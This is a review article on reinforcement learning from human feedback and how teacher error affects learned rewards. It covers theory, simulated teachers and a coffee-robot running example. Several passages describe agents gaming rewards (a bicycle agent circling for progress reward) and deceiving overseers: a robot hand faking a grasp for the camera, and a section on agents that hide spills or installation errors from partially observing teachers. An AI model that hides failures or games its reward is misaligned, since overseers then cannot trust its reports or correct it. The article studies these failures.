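# Whether agents can learn safely and efficiently from non-expert human teachers

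## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces the scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces that rule with human judgements. People look at samples of the agent's behaviour and pick the ones they prefer, and the agent trains to do more of what they like. Chatbots such as ChatGPT made the method famous, but its modern form began with experiments in video games and simulated robotics.

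Those experiments came with a claim about who can teach. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to be usable by non-experts, to work for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but perhaps not demonstrate it, to scale to large problems, and to take little of anyone's time. DeepMind, which developed the method with OpenAI, made a stronger claim in *Learning through human feedback*, that people "with no technical experience" could teach a complex goal, sometimes in 30 minutes, and that a person in the loop could spot and correct bad behaviour. There is a similar claim in research on self-driving cars, where *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (2021) credits human knowledge with helping agents solve driving tasks "safely and efficiently". The words "non-expert",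 "safely" and "efficiently" each cover several different things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

### Policy, reward and exploration

Take a robot that has to carry a full cup of coffee from a kitchen counter to a table. Many times a second it reads its camera and joint sensors and sends a command to its motors. The rule that turns readings into commands is its policy. After each command the robot receives a number, the reward, and the rewards from one attempt add up to a return, with later rewards usually counting a little less:

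return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes learning as the search for a policy with the highest expected return. The robot starts by moving more or less at random. When an attempt earns a higher return than usual, the algorithm makes the actions in it more likely next time.

Writing the reward is hard because it has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and as Christiano and colleagues point out for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, it is not clear which function would work. One point for a full cup on the table is close to what people want, but a robot moving at random will almost never earn it. So the engineer adds small rewards along the way, such as one for each centimetre the robot moves towards the table. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in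 Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts that when Randløv and Alstrøm tried this in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal, it rode in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly. The coffee robot could do the same if it gained points for approaching the table and lost none for moving away. Even a reward that works may miss something people care about. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a reward for a simulated backflip that its developers spent two hours writing. The robot trained on it did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on human choices.

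An agent can also cause harm while it is learning. It may have to get into dangerous situations before it can learn to avoid them, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) observe in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. Dropping a cup of hot liquid is harmless in simulation, but a real robot that does so can scald someone.

### The RLHF loop

RLHF keeps the trial-and-error machinery and swaps the engineer's reward for a learned one. With the coffee robot, the version that Christiano and colleagues built would run like this:

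1. The robot attempts the task under its current policy, and the computer stores recordings.
2. The computer selects two short clips (one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments) and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls a tie, or reports that the two cannot be compared. In the last case the program drops the pair.
3. A neural network called the reward model trains on all the choices so far. It assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, and training adjusts those numbers until the clips people preferred tend to have the higher totals.
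4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.
5. The changed policy produces new behaviour, the computer draws new clips from it, and the cycle starts again. In practice all these processes run at the same time.

The reward model saves human time by scoring the agent's behaviour in place of a person. Agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than one per cent of what the agents did. To make each judgement more informative, the system trained several reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

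People also need to keep judging new clips as the robot learns. If they judged clips only from the first day, when the robot mostly dropped the cup, the reward model would learn that dropping is bad but would have little basis for telling a smooth walk from a jerky one. DeepMind reports that when people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model overestimated the reward in situations it had no judgements about, and the agents picked up strange habits.

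### Other ways to teach

Comparison is one form of human-guided reinforcement learning. A teacher can also rate a single piece of behaviour while watching it. An early system called TAMER accepted ratings of −1, 0 or 1, and a later one called GUIDE, which *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on, accepts any value between −1 and 1. The teacher can also demonstrate the task for the agent to copy, or intervene by blocking the robot's action or taking the controls when the cup starts to tip.

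*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models most of these forms of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The options are two recorded behaviours in a comparison, a range of numbers in a rating, the possible changes to one behaviour in a correction, and every behaviour the robot could produce in a demonstration. This gives a rough idea of how much each form demands of the teacher. Choosing well between two clips is much easier than choosing well among all possible ways of crossing a kitchen, but it also conveys much less. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise say that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and suffer less from inconsistency, but that each one carries little information. Demonstrations carry more, but an agent that learns from them struggles to outdo its demonstrator.

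### Four kinds of expertise

A teacher can be skilled at a task but not at the robot's controls. A waiter who has carried coffee for twenty years may well spill half the cup when she uses a joystick to move a robot arm with six joints. A teenager who plays a lot of video games could have the reverse profile, steering the arm well but overfilling the cup. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) deals with teachers like the waiter, whose objective may be sound even though the demonstration fails for lack of expertise. It proposes that the robot estimate both the objective and the skill level from what it observes.

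A customer whose hands shake can't carry a full cup, but he can see whether the robot has spilled, so he can still rate its work. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) notes that a rater need not be an expert at performing the task and only has to judge behaviour accurately. That can be hard, because accurate judgement depends on what the rater can see. OpenAI describes a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it merely appeared to grasp it, which would have fooled the waiter as easily as the customer.

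Knowing how the agent learns is a separate kind of expertise. Our waiter, even after mastering the joystick, might give twenty perfect demonstrations along the same path and never show the robot how to recover from a stumble. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) trained novices in how to teach. The accuracy of what the robot then learned improved by 78.83% on average, and by 63.69% on skills the training had not covered. These were simple motor skills, but *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) also found benefits on tasks the training had not covered, and the robot's learning improved most on long ones.

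Engineers can sometimes close this last gap by changing the algorithm instead of the teacher. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that whether people praise an action depends on how well the agent currently performs. For example, someone who praises an agent for bringing a half-full cup to the table the first time will have stopped by the tenth. An algorithm that treats ratings as a fixed scale would treat the missing praise as evidence that half-full cups had become worse. MacGlashan and colleagues wrote an algorithm that interprets praise relative to the agent's current behaviour, so the teacher doesn't need to know anything about the algorithm.

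The forms of feedback draw on these abilities in different proportions, and they reach the agent at different moments:

| Form | With the cup | Expertise it mainly needs | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick the better of two recorded attempts | Judging | After the behaviour |
| Rating | Score an attempt while watching | Judging, on a steady scale | During the behaviour or just after |
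| Demonstration | Steer the arm to the table | The task and the controls | Usually before the agent tries |
| Intervention | Take over as the cup tips | Judging quickly; the task and the controls as well if the teacher steers | Before the spill, if the teacher is fast enough |

Knowledge of how the agent learns can help with any of them. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) stress that expertise varies between teachers and, for a single teacher, between parts of a task. "Non-expert" therefore tells a reader very little unless the type of expertise is specified. For example, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, report gains without "specific requirements on participants' expertise and experience", which could refer to driving, handling a simulator's steering wheel, or machine learning.

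### Five claims in one

"Efficiently" has at least two meanings. Feedback efficiency is how much human time, or how many judgements, the agent needs to reach a given performance. Sample efficiency is how much interaction with the environment it needs. OpenAI's simulated robot learned to backflip with under an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. Those 70 hours hardly matter in a simulator that runs faster than real time, but for a physical robot in a kitchen they would be most of the training time, however little the teacher had to do.

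The quality of the final policy, meaning how well the robot carries the cup after training, is also a separate matter. Researchers who know the true reward can measure it directly. Otherwise they have to ask people, who may share the teachers' blind spots.

"Safely" can also refer either to the harm an agent does while it learns (training-time safety) or to the harm its learned policy does afterwards. Comparison feedback by itself does little for training-time safety, because the person sees a clip only after any harm in it has happened. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) call the risks of such after-the-fact methods "unbounded" in settings like driving, and prefer a person who can take over during the action. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robotics system, a learned program makes the routine decisions about when to step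 in and what to do, while human takeover remains as a safety backstop.

Good safety results during training can hide unsafe behavior when the agent acts alone. In their 2021 work on driving, Peng and colleagues used a program as the guardian. They warned that unless training limits interventions, the agent can come to rely on being rescued. It drives dangerously, the guardian takes over, and the agent scores very well until it has to drive alone.

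### Adding to a reward or replacing it

How much a teacher's mistakes matter depends on whether the agent has any other information about its goal. Kaufmann and colleagues reserve the term RLHF for cases where human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". They contrast it with assisted reinforcement learning, in which outside information helps the agent reach a goal that a programmed reward already defines. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, make much the same distinction between people who speed up an agent's learning and people whose feedback replaces a missing reward.

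Suppose the coffee robot earns a programmed point for each full cup delivered, plus ratings from a teacher. If the teacher wrongly gives the shorter route round the sofa low ratings, the points for delivered cups still favour that route, and with enough experience the robot may learn to take it. GUIDE likewise combines live ratings with a sparse reward at the end of the task. *CueLearner* (2025) notes that access to a programmed reward also reduces the need for human data.

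Wu and colleagues built the correction into their algorithm. Their driving agent uses the programmed reward to estimate how good any action is. When a person takes the wheel, the agent compares the estimated value of the person's action with that of its own. The weight on imitating the person is zero unless the person's action looks better, in which case it rises with the gap. The weight also shrinks as training goes on. This may explain why clumsy participants might do little damage, but it depends on a programmed reward, which strict RLHF does not have.

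A programmed reward gives no automatic protection, as the circling bicycle showed. Bahrpeyma sets out the classical condition under which an added signal leaves the best policy unchanged. Each situation s has a fixed score Φ(s), such as closeness to the table, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted extras cancel down to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start), so riding in circles along the way earns no extra reward. A person's live ratings need not take that form, so the guarantee does not generally cover them, but the damage can still be noticed by comparing the agent's behaviour with the original task. Where feedback replaces the reward, there is no separate task to compare with, and a teacher who dislikes the short route makes the long one correct by definition.

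The form of feedback does not determine whether an agent also learns from a programmed reward or depends wholly on its teacher. Interventions can supplement a reward, but they can also replace it, as in the 2025 system of Peng and colleagues, which has no programmed reward. When a person takes over, the system gives a high value to what the person did and a low value to what the agent was about to do, then spreads those values to the rest of its experience. An agent also depends wholly on its teacher when the experimenter knows the game score but hides it from the agent and uses it only to measure results.

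### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof applies to every teacher who meets its assumptions, including teachers who could not be recruited for a study. Finding out whether real people meet those assumptions requires observing how people teach, and MacGlashan and colleagues found that one common assumption is false.

Simulated teachers are programs that answer from a known reward, with mistakes added on purpose. They let researchers raise the error rate step by step and rerun everything else unchanged, which is impractical with human volunteers. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such tests as "indicative", which seems right, because simulated teachers make only the kinds of mistakes their programmers thought of. Experiments with people can include unanticipated mistakes, but they cost more, so they tend to be small (Wu and colleagues had 40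 participants). Many also use tasks with a known score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) cites this as an advantage of the games, since the score allows an objective check. But if a task has a reliable score, somebody could write its reward, and RLHF exists for tasks where that isn't possible. Experiments with language models come nearer to those tasks, but it is hard to find a trustworthy answer against which to check the raters.

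Records of deployed systems show real users at a scale no laboratory can match. According to *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), such observation gives reliable measurements of quality and user experience. These records are much weaker evidence about causes, because a company may change its raters, instructions and model between one release and the next. It may also be unclear what would count as a rater's mistake. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make explicit whether raters are extending the designers' own views, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising authority on behalf of the public. A rater who prefers a flattering answer to an accurate one provides poor evidence about the facts, but it is harder to call her choice a mistake if her job was to speak for the public.

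## Theory: what a teacher's mistakes do to the learned goal

A reward model has to infer what a teacher wants from the teacher's choices. That requires an assumption about how people choose, and most RLHF theory starts by assuming that people pick the better of two behaviours more reliably when the difference between them is bigger.

### From choices to rewards

Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that two recorded behaviours earn by the teacher's own standards. In the standard model, the teacher prefers behaviour 1 with probability

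P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))).

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function, and β measures the teacher's reliability. A teacher with β = 0 picks at random, while one with a very large β picks the better clip almost every time. If a smooth delivery of coffee is worth one point more than a jerky one, a teacher with β = 1 picks the smooth one about 73% of the time, and a teacher with β = 0.2 picks it about 55% of the time.

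To fit the reward model, the computer puts the model's current rewards into the same formula and checks what probability P̂ they gave to each choice the teacher actually made. It then adjusts the rewards to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ log P̂(chosen behaviour preferred to rejected behaviour).

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the model gave the chosen clip a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave the clip a 27% chance. With enough comparisons, the predicted percentages approach the real ones, and the reward differences follow from them.

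### What random error costs

Suppose a fixed share e of the labels is reversed, perhaps because the teacher sometimes presses the wrong button. If two deliveries are so similar that a careful teacher would pick the better one only 60% of the time, the better one has a lead of 20 percentage points. With 10% of labels reversed, it is labeled better 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time, and its lead falls to 16 points. With 30% reversed, it is labeled better 54% of the time and leads by 8 points. In general, the reversals multiply the lead by 1 − 2e.

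The chance variation in each label hardly changes, because each one was close to a coin toss already. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so it takes four times as many labels to detect a lead half the size. This gives the rule

labels needed ∝ 1/(1 − 2e)².

Compared with no flips at all, 10% error requires about 1.6 times as many labels, 30% error about 6 times as many and 45% error 100 times as many. A teacher with 30% error therefore needs about four times as many labels as one with 10% error. These ratios are approximate. When one clip is obviously better, the ratio between the two teachers is somewhat higher, but both need few labels. A majority vote is right about 95% of the time with three labels at 10% error, or about fifteen at 30%.

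The calculation assumes that flips are independent, equally likely whatever the clips show, and affect fewer than half of the labels. Under those conditions, an unskilled teacher slows learning, but the behaviours are still ranked correctly in the end. However, the reward model underestimates large differences if it makes no allowance for flips. With 30% error, no behaviour can win more than 70% of its comparisons, and at β = 1 the formula converts 70% into a difference of only 0.85 points, however bad the losing behaviour was.

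### When more teachers do not help

When teachers err independently, a majority vote reduces mistakes only if each teacher is more likely to be right than wrong. If three teachers each err 30% of the time, the majority is wrong when all three err (0.3³ = 0.027) or exactly two do (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189), which totals 21.6%. With 101 such teachers, the majority would almost never be wrong. But suppose the robot has spilled coffee behind the cup, where the camera doesn't show it, and each teacher has a 60% chance of preferring that clip to a slower, clean delivery. The teachers still judge independently, but the camera angle they share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. The majority is then wrong 64.8% of the time with three teachers and about 98% of the time with 101.

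Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, put both effects into one theorem. An agent makes K attempts at a task, and after each one M teachers compare it with an attempt by a fixed reference policy. Each teacher's probability of preferring the agent's attempt may differ from that of an ideal judge, but over all K attempts these differences add up to no more than ω. The theorem concerns regret, which is the agent's total shortfall compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Shi and colleagues' algorithm keeps regret to

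√(K/M) + ω,

and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms.

With 10,000 attempts and ω = 50, one teacher gives 100 + 50, four teachers give 50 + 50, and a hundred give 10 + 50. The second term stays at 50 because in the worst case all the teachers deviate in the same direction. A total of 50 is small, since a teacher with a constant bias of 10 percentage points would reach 1,000 over those attempts. That total would keep growing as long as the agent kept learning, so the agent might never stop making the mistake.

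The result also depends on how the algorithm combines the labels. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which pooling the labels as if they were all unbiased raises regret to around ω√K, which would be 5,000 here. Their algorithm weights the comparisons to avoid this. The theorem assumes that the teachers' labels are independent once the two attempts are fixed. It also assumes that a single ideal standard exists, so it doesn't cover teachers who want different things.

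### Getting the teacher's reliability wrong

In the logistic formula, β only multiplies the reward difference. A designer who assumes β = 1 for a teacher whose β is really 0.5 will learn every reward at half its true size, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves a matching result for agents that learn from demonstrations. With unlimited data, a wrong β is the only error in the noisy-choice model that is guaranteed to preserve the whole ranking. Many more errors are harmless if the agent only needs to find the best policy. In that case, it is enough that the demonstrator takes the best actions more often than any others.

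The size of the rewards matters when the agent's objective includes another term with its own scale. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an objective for language models that includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling that penalty.

When data are scarce, it is also worse to overestimate β than to underestimate it. Suppose a teacher picks the worse of two clips that differ by one point. Under the true reward, this mistake has a 27% chance at β = 1 but only a 0.7% chance at β = 5, so a learner that assumes β = 5 will treat it as strong evidence against the true reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward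 falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. But if the teacher is perfect, the true reward remains a best fit even when the assumed β is far too low. They recommend measuring β by asking people for feedback on a goal the researcher already knows, or otherwise erring on the low side. In their simulations, comparisons conveyed more than demonstrations when β was low, as with an unskilled teacher, but less when β was high.

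Errors become serious when β varies with the situation. Suppose a late delivery is 1 point worse than a perfect one, and carrying hot coffee over a toddler's head is 4 points worse. The teacher spots lateness easily (β = 2) but often misses the toddler, who is at the edge of the picture (β = 0.2). The teacher therefore prefers the perfect delivery to the late one 88% of the time, and to the dangerous one 69% of the time. A reward model that assumes β = 1 throughout will learn a penalty of 2 points for lateness and 0.8 points for the danger. Most of the teacher's choices were correct for both pairs, yet a robot trained on them would carry the cup over the toddler to save time. More labels of the same kind would only make those two estimates more precise. *The Expertise Problem* allows for this by making β depend on both the teacher and the pair of clips, and tests the idea with simulated specialists.

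### Wrong models of how people choose

People also depart from the logistic model in ways that no single β describes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person on a grid who can see only the nearer of two rewards and walks to it. A learner that assumes ordinary noisy choice concludes that the other reward can't be much larger. In the paper's experiments, this wrong assumption impaired learning far more than the irrationality did, since a learner with the right model could allow for short-sightedness.

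A learner can also be wrong about what the teacher could have chosen. Someone who buys peanuts in a shop that has run out of almonds hasn't shown that she prefers peanuts to almonds. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that the harm varies greatly with the type of mistake. In the most extreme case, the learner treats the teacher's feedback as the worst possible for the true reward and moves strongly towards the opposite goal.

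No model of people will ever be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one about learning from demonstrations. The first applies to any task with continuous actions. However small the permitted gap between the model and the person, some possible demonstrator within it leads the learner to a squared error more than half the largest possible. This demonstrator is very contrived, with biases at exactly the actions that ended up in the data. The second theorem adds a condition, strong log-concavity, which roughly means that making an option more rewarding never turns people away from it. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average gap between model and person, where c measures how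 strongly the condition holds. The paper's tests, including one with real people's demonstrations in a spacecraft-landing game, were in line with the second theorem.

Skalse and Abate are less optimistic about two errors, being wrong about how much the person discounts later rewards and being wrong about what each action leads to. They proved that neither is safe in general but supposed that small errors would do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) then proved that a very wide class of models is not robust to any error in either, however small. Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues largely because they want a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward and that behaviour changes smoothly with it.

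These results may overstate the problem for comparison feedback, because a person who compares two finished attempts doesn't have to plan anything. When people compare clips that last only a second or two, though, they still have to guess what would have happened next.

### Teachers who see only part of what happened

A teacher with sound judgement can still mislead an agent if the teacher cannot see everything the agent does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, replace the true rewards in the logistic formula with the rewards the teacher expects given what is visible. If the designers train as though the teacher saw everything, the agent learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the teacher.

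For example, suppose a clean delivery is worth 10 points and a spill 0, and a teacher who sees a clean table is 90% sure it is clean. The teacher then gives a clean-looking clip 9 points. One policy carries the cup normally and spills in plain view 40% of the time, so its true average is 6 and the teacher's average score for it is 5.4. Another approaches at an awkward angle, where the robot's arm hides any spill, and spills half the time. Its true average is 5, but the teacher scores it 9, so training favours it. A more suspicious teacher, only 50% sure that a clean-looking table is clean, would give the two policies average scores of 3 and 5, so training would still favour the worse one.

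Suspicion can help when honest success looks different from concealment. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a software assistant has to install the CUDA package and can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the installation failed secretly or the assistant never tried it. An assistant trained by a trusting user learns to hide errors, while one trained by a sufficiently suspicious user learns to install the package openly. In simulations, the switch came at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

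Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation prints no message, and a user who distrusts silence teaches the assistant to print long logs they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent sacrifices real performance so that the teacher won't underestimate it. They call hiding errors deceptive inflation, because it makes the teacher overestimate the agent. They prove that if the teacher's observations contain no randomness, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these two behaviors, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

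A second camera, or knowing what an agent might conceal, helps a teacher more here than skill at the task. (Raters of language models can see the whole answer and still be misled if it is persuasive.) Designers can also build the teacher's beliefs into the algorithm. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, using beliefs they knew exactly. The agent found the best policy in three. In the other, the teacher's choices didn't contain enough information to identify the right goal.

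### Rewards the feedback cannot tell apart

Feedback can leave the goal uncertain even when the teacher sees everything and the data are unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible. If people compare whole attempts and make logistic errors at a known β, their choices determine the reward except for two kinds of change. One is a harmless progress bonus of the kind Bahrpeyma describes, with equal Φ at every starting point. The other is any change to the reward for events that can't occur in the training environment. Neither matters while the robot stays in the same kitchen, but if that kitchen has no stairs, the robot can't learn from the feedback how bad it is to fall down them.

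A teacher who never makes mistakes reveals less about how strongly she prefers one outcome to another than a teacher who sometimes does. Suppose she always picks a full cup over a half-full one, and a half-full one over an empty one. The robot can take a fast route that delivers a full cup half the time and an empty one otherwise, or a slow route that always delivers half a cup. The right choice depends on whether half a cup is worth more than half as much as a full one, and the robot can't learn that from her choices. A noisier teacher might prefer full to half-full 60% of the time and half-full to empty 90% of the time. By the logistic formula, half a cup is then worth about 84% as much as a full one, so the slow route is better. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on errors having exactly the assumed form, which real teachers' errors are unlikely to have.

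When several rewards fit the feedback equally well, most algorithms pick one arbitrarily and train on it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across those rewards. If the feedback fits both "stairs are harmless" and "stairs are disastrous", the robot goes round the stairs and loses a few seconds at most. Lazzati and Metelli also calculate the worst-case loss that remains with this choice, which they call the uninformativeness of the feedback. If it is too high, the designers need more feedback or have to accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm handles a narrower problem, estimating how much better one given policy is than another.

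### Rare and dangerous situations

Random errors average out only in situations that teachers have judged many times. Suppose one comparison in a thousand shows the robot near a child. Out of 5,000 comparisons, about five will cover that situation, and if each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of five labels will be wrong 16% of the time. If a situation turns up once in 10,000 comparisons, there is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 covers it. The reward model will still assign it a reward, based on other situations it treats as similar.

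If the comparisons come from a fixed data set, theorists usually recommend pessimism, which means marking down actions with little data behind them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) shows that training on the reward that best fits the comparisons can produce a bad policy, while pessimism gives a near-optimal one if the data cover good behaviour well enough. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) extends this approach to data in which a fraction of the comparisons is corrupted, with different methods for different assumptions about coverage. For example, a pessimistic robot would avoid an unfamiliar manoeuvre near a child if it had a familiar alternative.

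Agents that collect feedback as they learn often follow the opposite principle, optimism. The algorithms of Shi and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues favour behaviour that might turn out to be very good, so that they can find out whether it is. This reduces the number of comparisons the agent needs, but in a real kitchen the agent could try a manoeuvre near a child without knowing whether it is safe. A regret bound limits the total reward lost to such trials but doesn't rule out any one of them, so it only weakly guarantees safety during training.

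Comparisons are also a poor way to convey how bad a disaster would be. At β = 1, a perfect delivery beats one that is 5 points worse 99.3% of the time, and one that is 10 points worse 99.995% of the time. To tell the two worse deliveries apart, the learner has to notice that the first wins about once in 150 comparisons and the second about once in 22,000. Chen and colleagues explain that this is why earlier guarantees for online RLHF required a number of samples that grew exponentially with the range of rewards. Their algorithm reduces this to polynomial growth, assuming logistic choice and bounded rewards, by regularly updating the policy that supplies the rival answer. This keeps the two answers closer in quality, so the choice between them stays informative. The method helps the agent find the best behaviour, but it helps much less in measuring how much worse a scald is than a spill, since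 neither will appear often among good attempts.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that cares specifically about bad outcomes. It tries to maximise its average return over the worst fraction α of its attempts, while an adversary flips up to C of the K labels. Apart from lower-order terms and logarithmic factors, their algorithm keeps regret to

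(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features that make up the reward and κ is a lower limit on the steepness of the choice curve. Moving from all attempts (α = 1) to the worst 1% (α = 0.01) multiplies the first term, which comes from ordinary statistical error, by 10. It multiplies the second term, which comes from flipped labels, by 100, because each attempt in the worst 1% can count a hundred times as much as it would in an ordinary average.

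The bound holds no matter which comparisons are flipped, so it also covers honest teachers who all misjudge the same hazard, as long as the total number of flips stays within C. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the designers know the choice curve and an upper limit on the number of flips, and that the agent knows how its environment responds. Ni and Lai extend the result to unknown environments with a finite number of states. Their algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons about poorly understood behaviour, so a correct warning about an unfamiliar hazard can also count for less.

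Training can then make a rare mistake common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a part that reflects what people would really accept and a spurious part that happened to do well in the comparisons. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training multiplies the probability of each behaviour by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where a smaller λ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the robot blocks the camera with its arm in 1% of its early attempts, and the reward model overrates those attempts by 3 points. Other things being equal, training raises their share to 17% at λ = 1 and to 80% at λ = 0.5. The paper gives an example in which such training lowers the rate of truly acceptable behaviour even though the reward had looked accurate beforehand. New comparisons during training will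 correct this only if teachers can tell that something is wrong even when the arm blocks their view.

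## Simulated teachers: experiments with programmed mistakes

The theory assumes that teachers' errors follow a formula. A simulated teacher answers from a known reward, and researchers can program its errors to follow such a formula. They can then see how the errors affect neural networks learning long tasks, which most of the proofs do not cover.

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a standard set of simulated teachers that make mistakes. They would have preferred to use people, but a person's reward function can't be observed directly, and people answer too slowly for researchers to test many algorithms. A simulated teacher answers immediately, and the reward function behind its answers can also be used to evaluate the trained agent. Earlier simulations had used teachers that never made mistakes, which Lee and colleagues considered unrealistic.

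### One mistake at a time

Each imperfect teacher in *B-Pref* differs from the perfect one in only one way, so the researchers can trace any loss of performance to that difference.

| Teacher | Rule | With the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward | Never misjudges a delivery |
| Noisy | Chooses by the logistic formula with β = 1 | Errs mostly when two deliveries are nearly as good |
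| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, then reverses 10% of answers | Sometimes presses the wrong button, even after an obvious spill |
| Short-sighted | Counts each moment 0.9 times as much as the next | Forgives an early spill if the clip ends well |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward | Declines to choose between two bad deliveries |
| Indifferent | Calls a tie if the totals are close | Won't choose between two equally full cups |

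Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms with these teachers. PrefPPO is an updated version of the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues. In PEBBLE, a newer algorithm, the agent first explores widely without reward, so that the earliest clips differ enough to be worth comparing. PEBBLE also reuses old experience, rescoring all of it whenever the reward model changes. The agents had to walk with two or four legs, press a button with a robot arm, or sweep an object into place.

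PEBBLE and PrefPPO both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers, and often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, by the widest margin with the robot arm. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and indifferent teachers produced better agents than the perfect teacher, who had to choose every time. This suggests that teachers should be allowed to say when they are unsure.

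The rule from the theory section implies that reversing 10% of labels should multiply the number needed by only about 1.6. But the number of labels in these experiments was fixed, and a neural network can memorise a wrong label instead of averaging it out. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a standard remedy that makes the training targets less extreme, but it did not help.

### Where the mistakes fall

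Two teachers with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the share of wrong labels fixed and changed which pairs received them. Their main algorithm, RIME, has a filter for bad labels. It distrusts any label that strongly contradicts the reward model's own prediction. These are some of the average returns at the end of training:

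| Wrong labels | Two-legged walker | Running cheetah | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 848 | 652 | 575 |
| 30%, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| 30%, on pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| 30%, on pairs the reward model finds hardest | 498 | 182 | 195 |

Each figure averages five runs, with standard deviations from 83 to 270, so many of the gaps could be due to chance. Moving the mistakes to the hardest pairs had its clearest effect on the cheetah, where it cut the return from 473 to 182, and from 309 to 2 when 40% of the labels were wrong. The filter relies on confident predictions, so it has few to use when the reward model is uncertain. RIME was not the best algorithm in 94% of the cheetah comparisons, although its three rivals had no filter.

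Lee and colleagues found that choosing questions about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain gave the best results on the four-legged robot. If people also find those pairs hardest, their answers will be least reliable on the questions that save the most human time.

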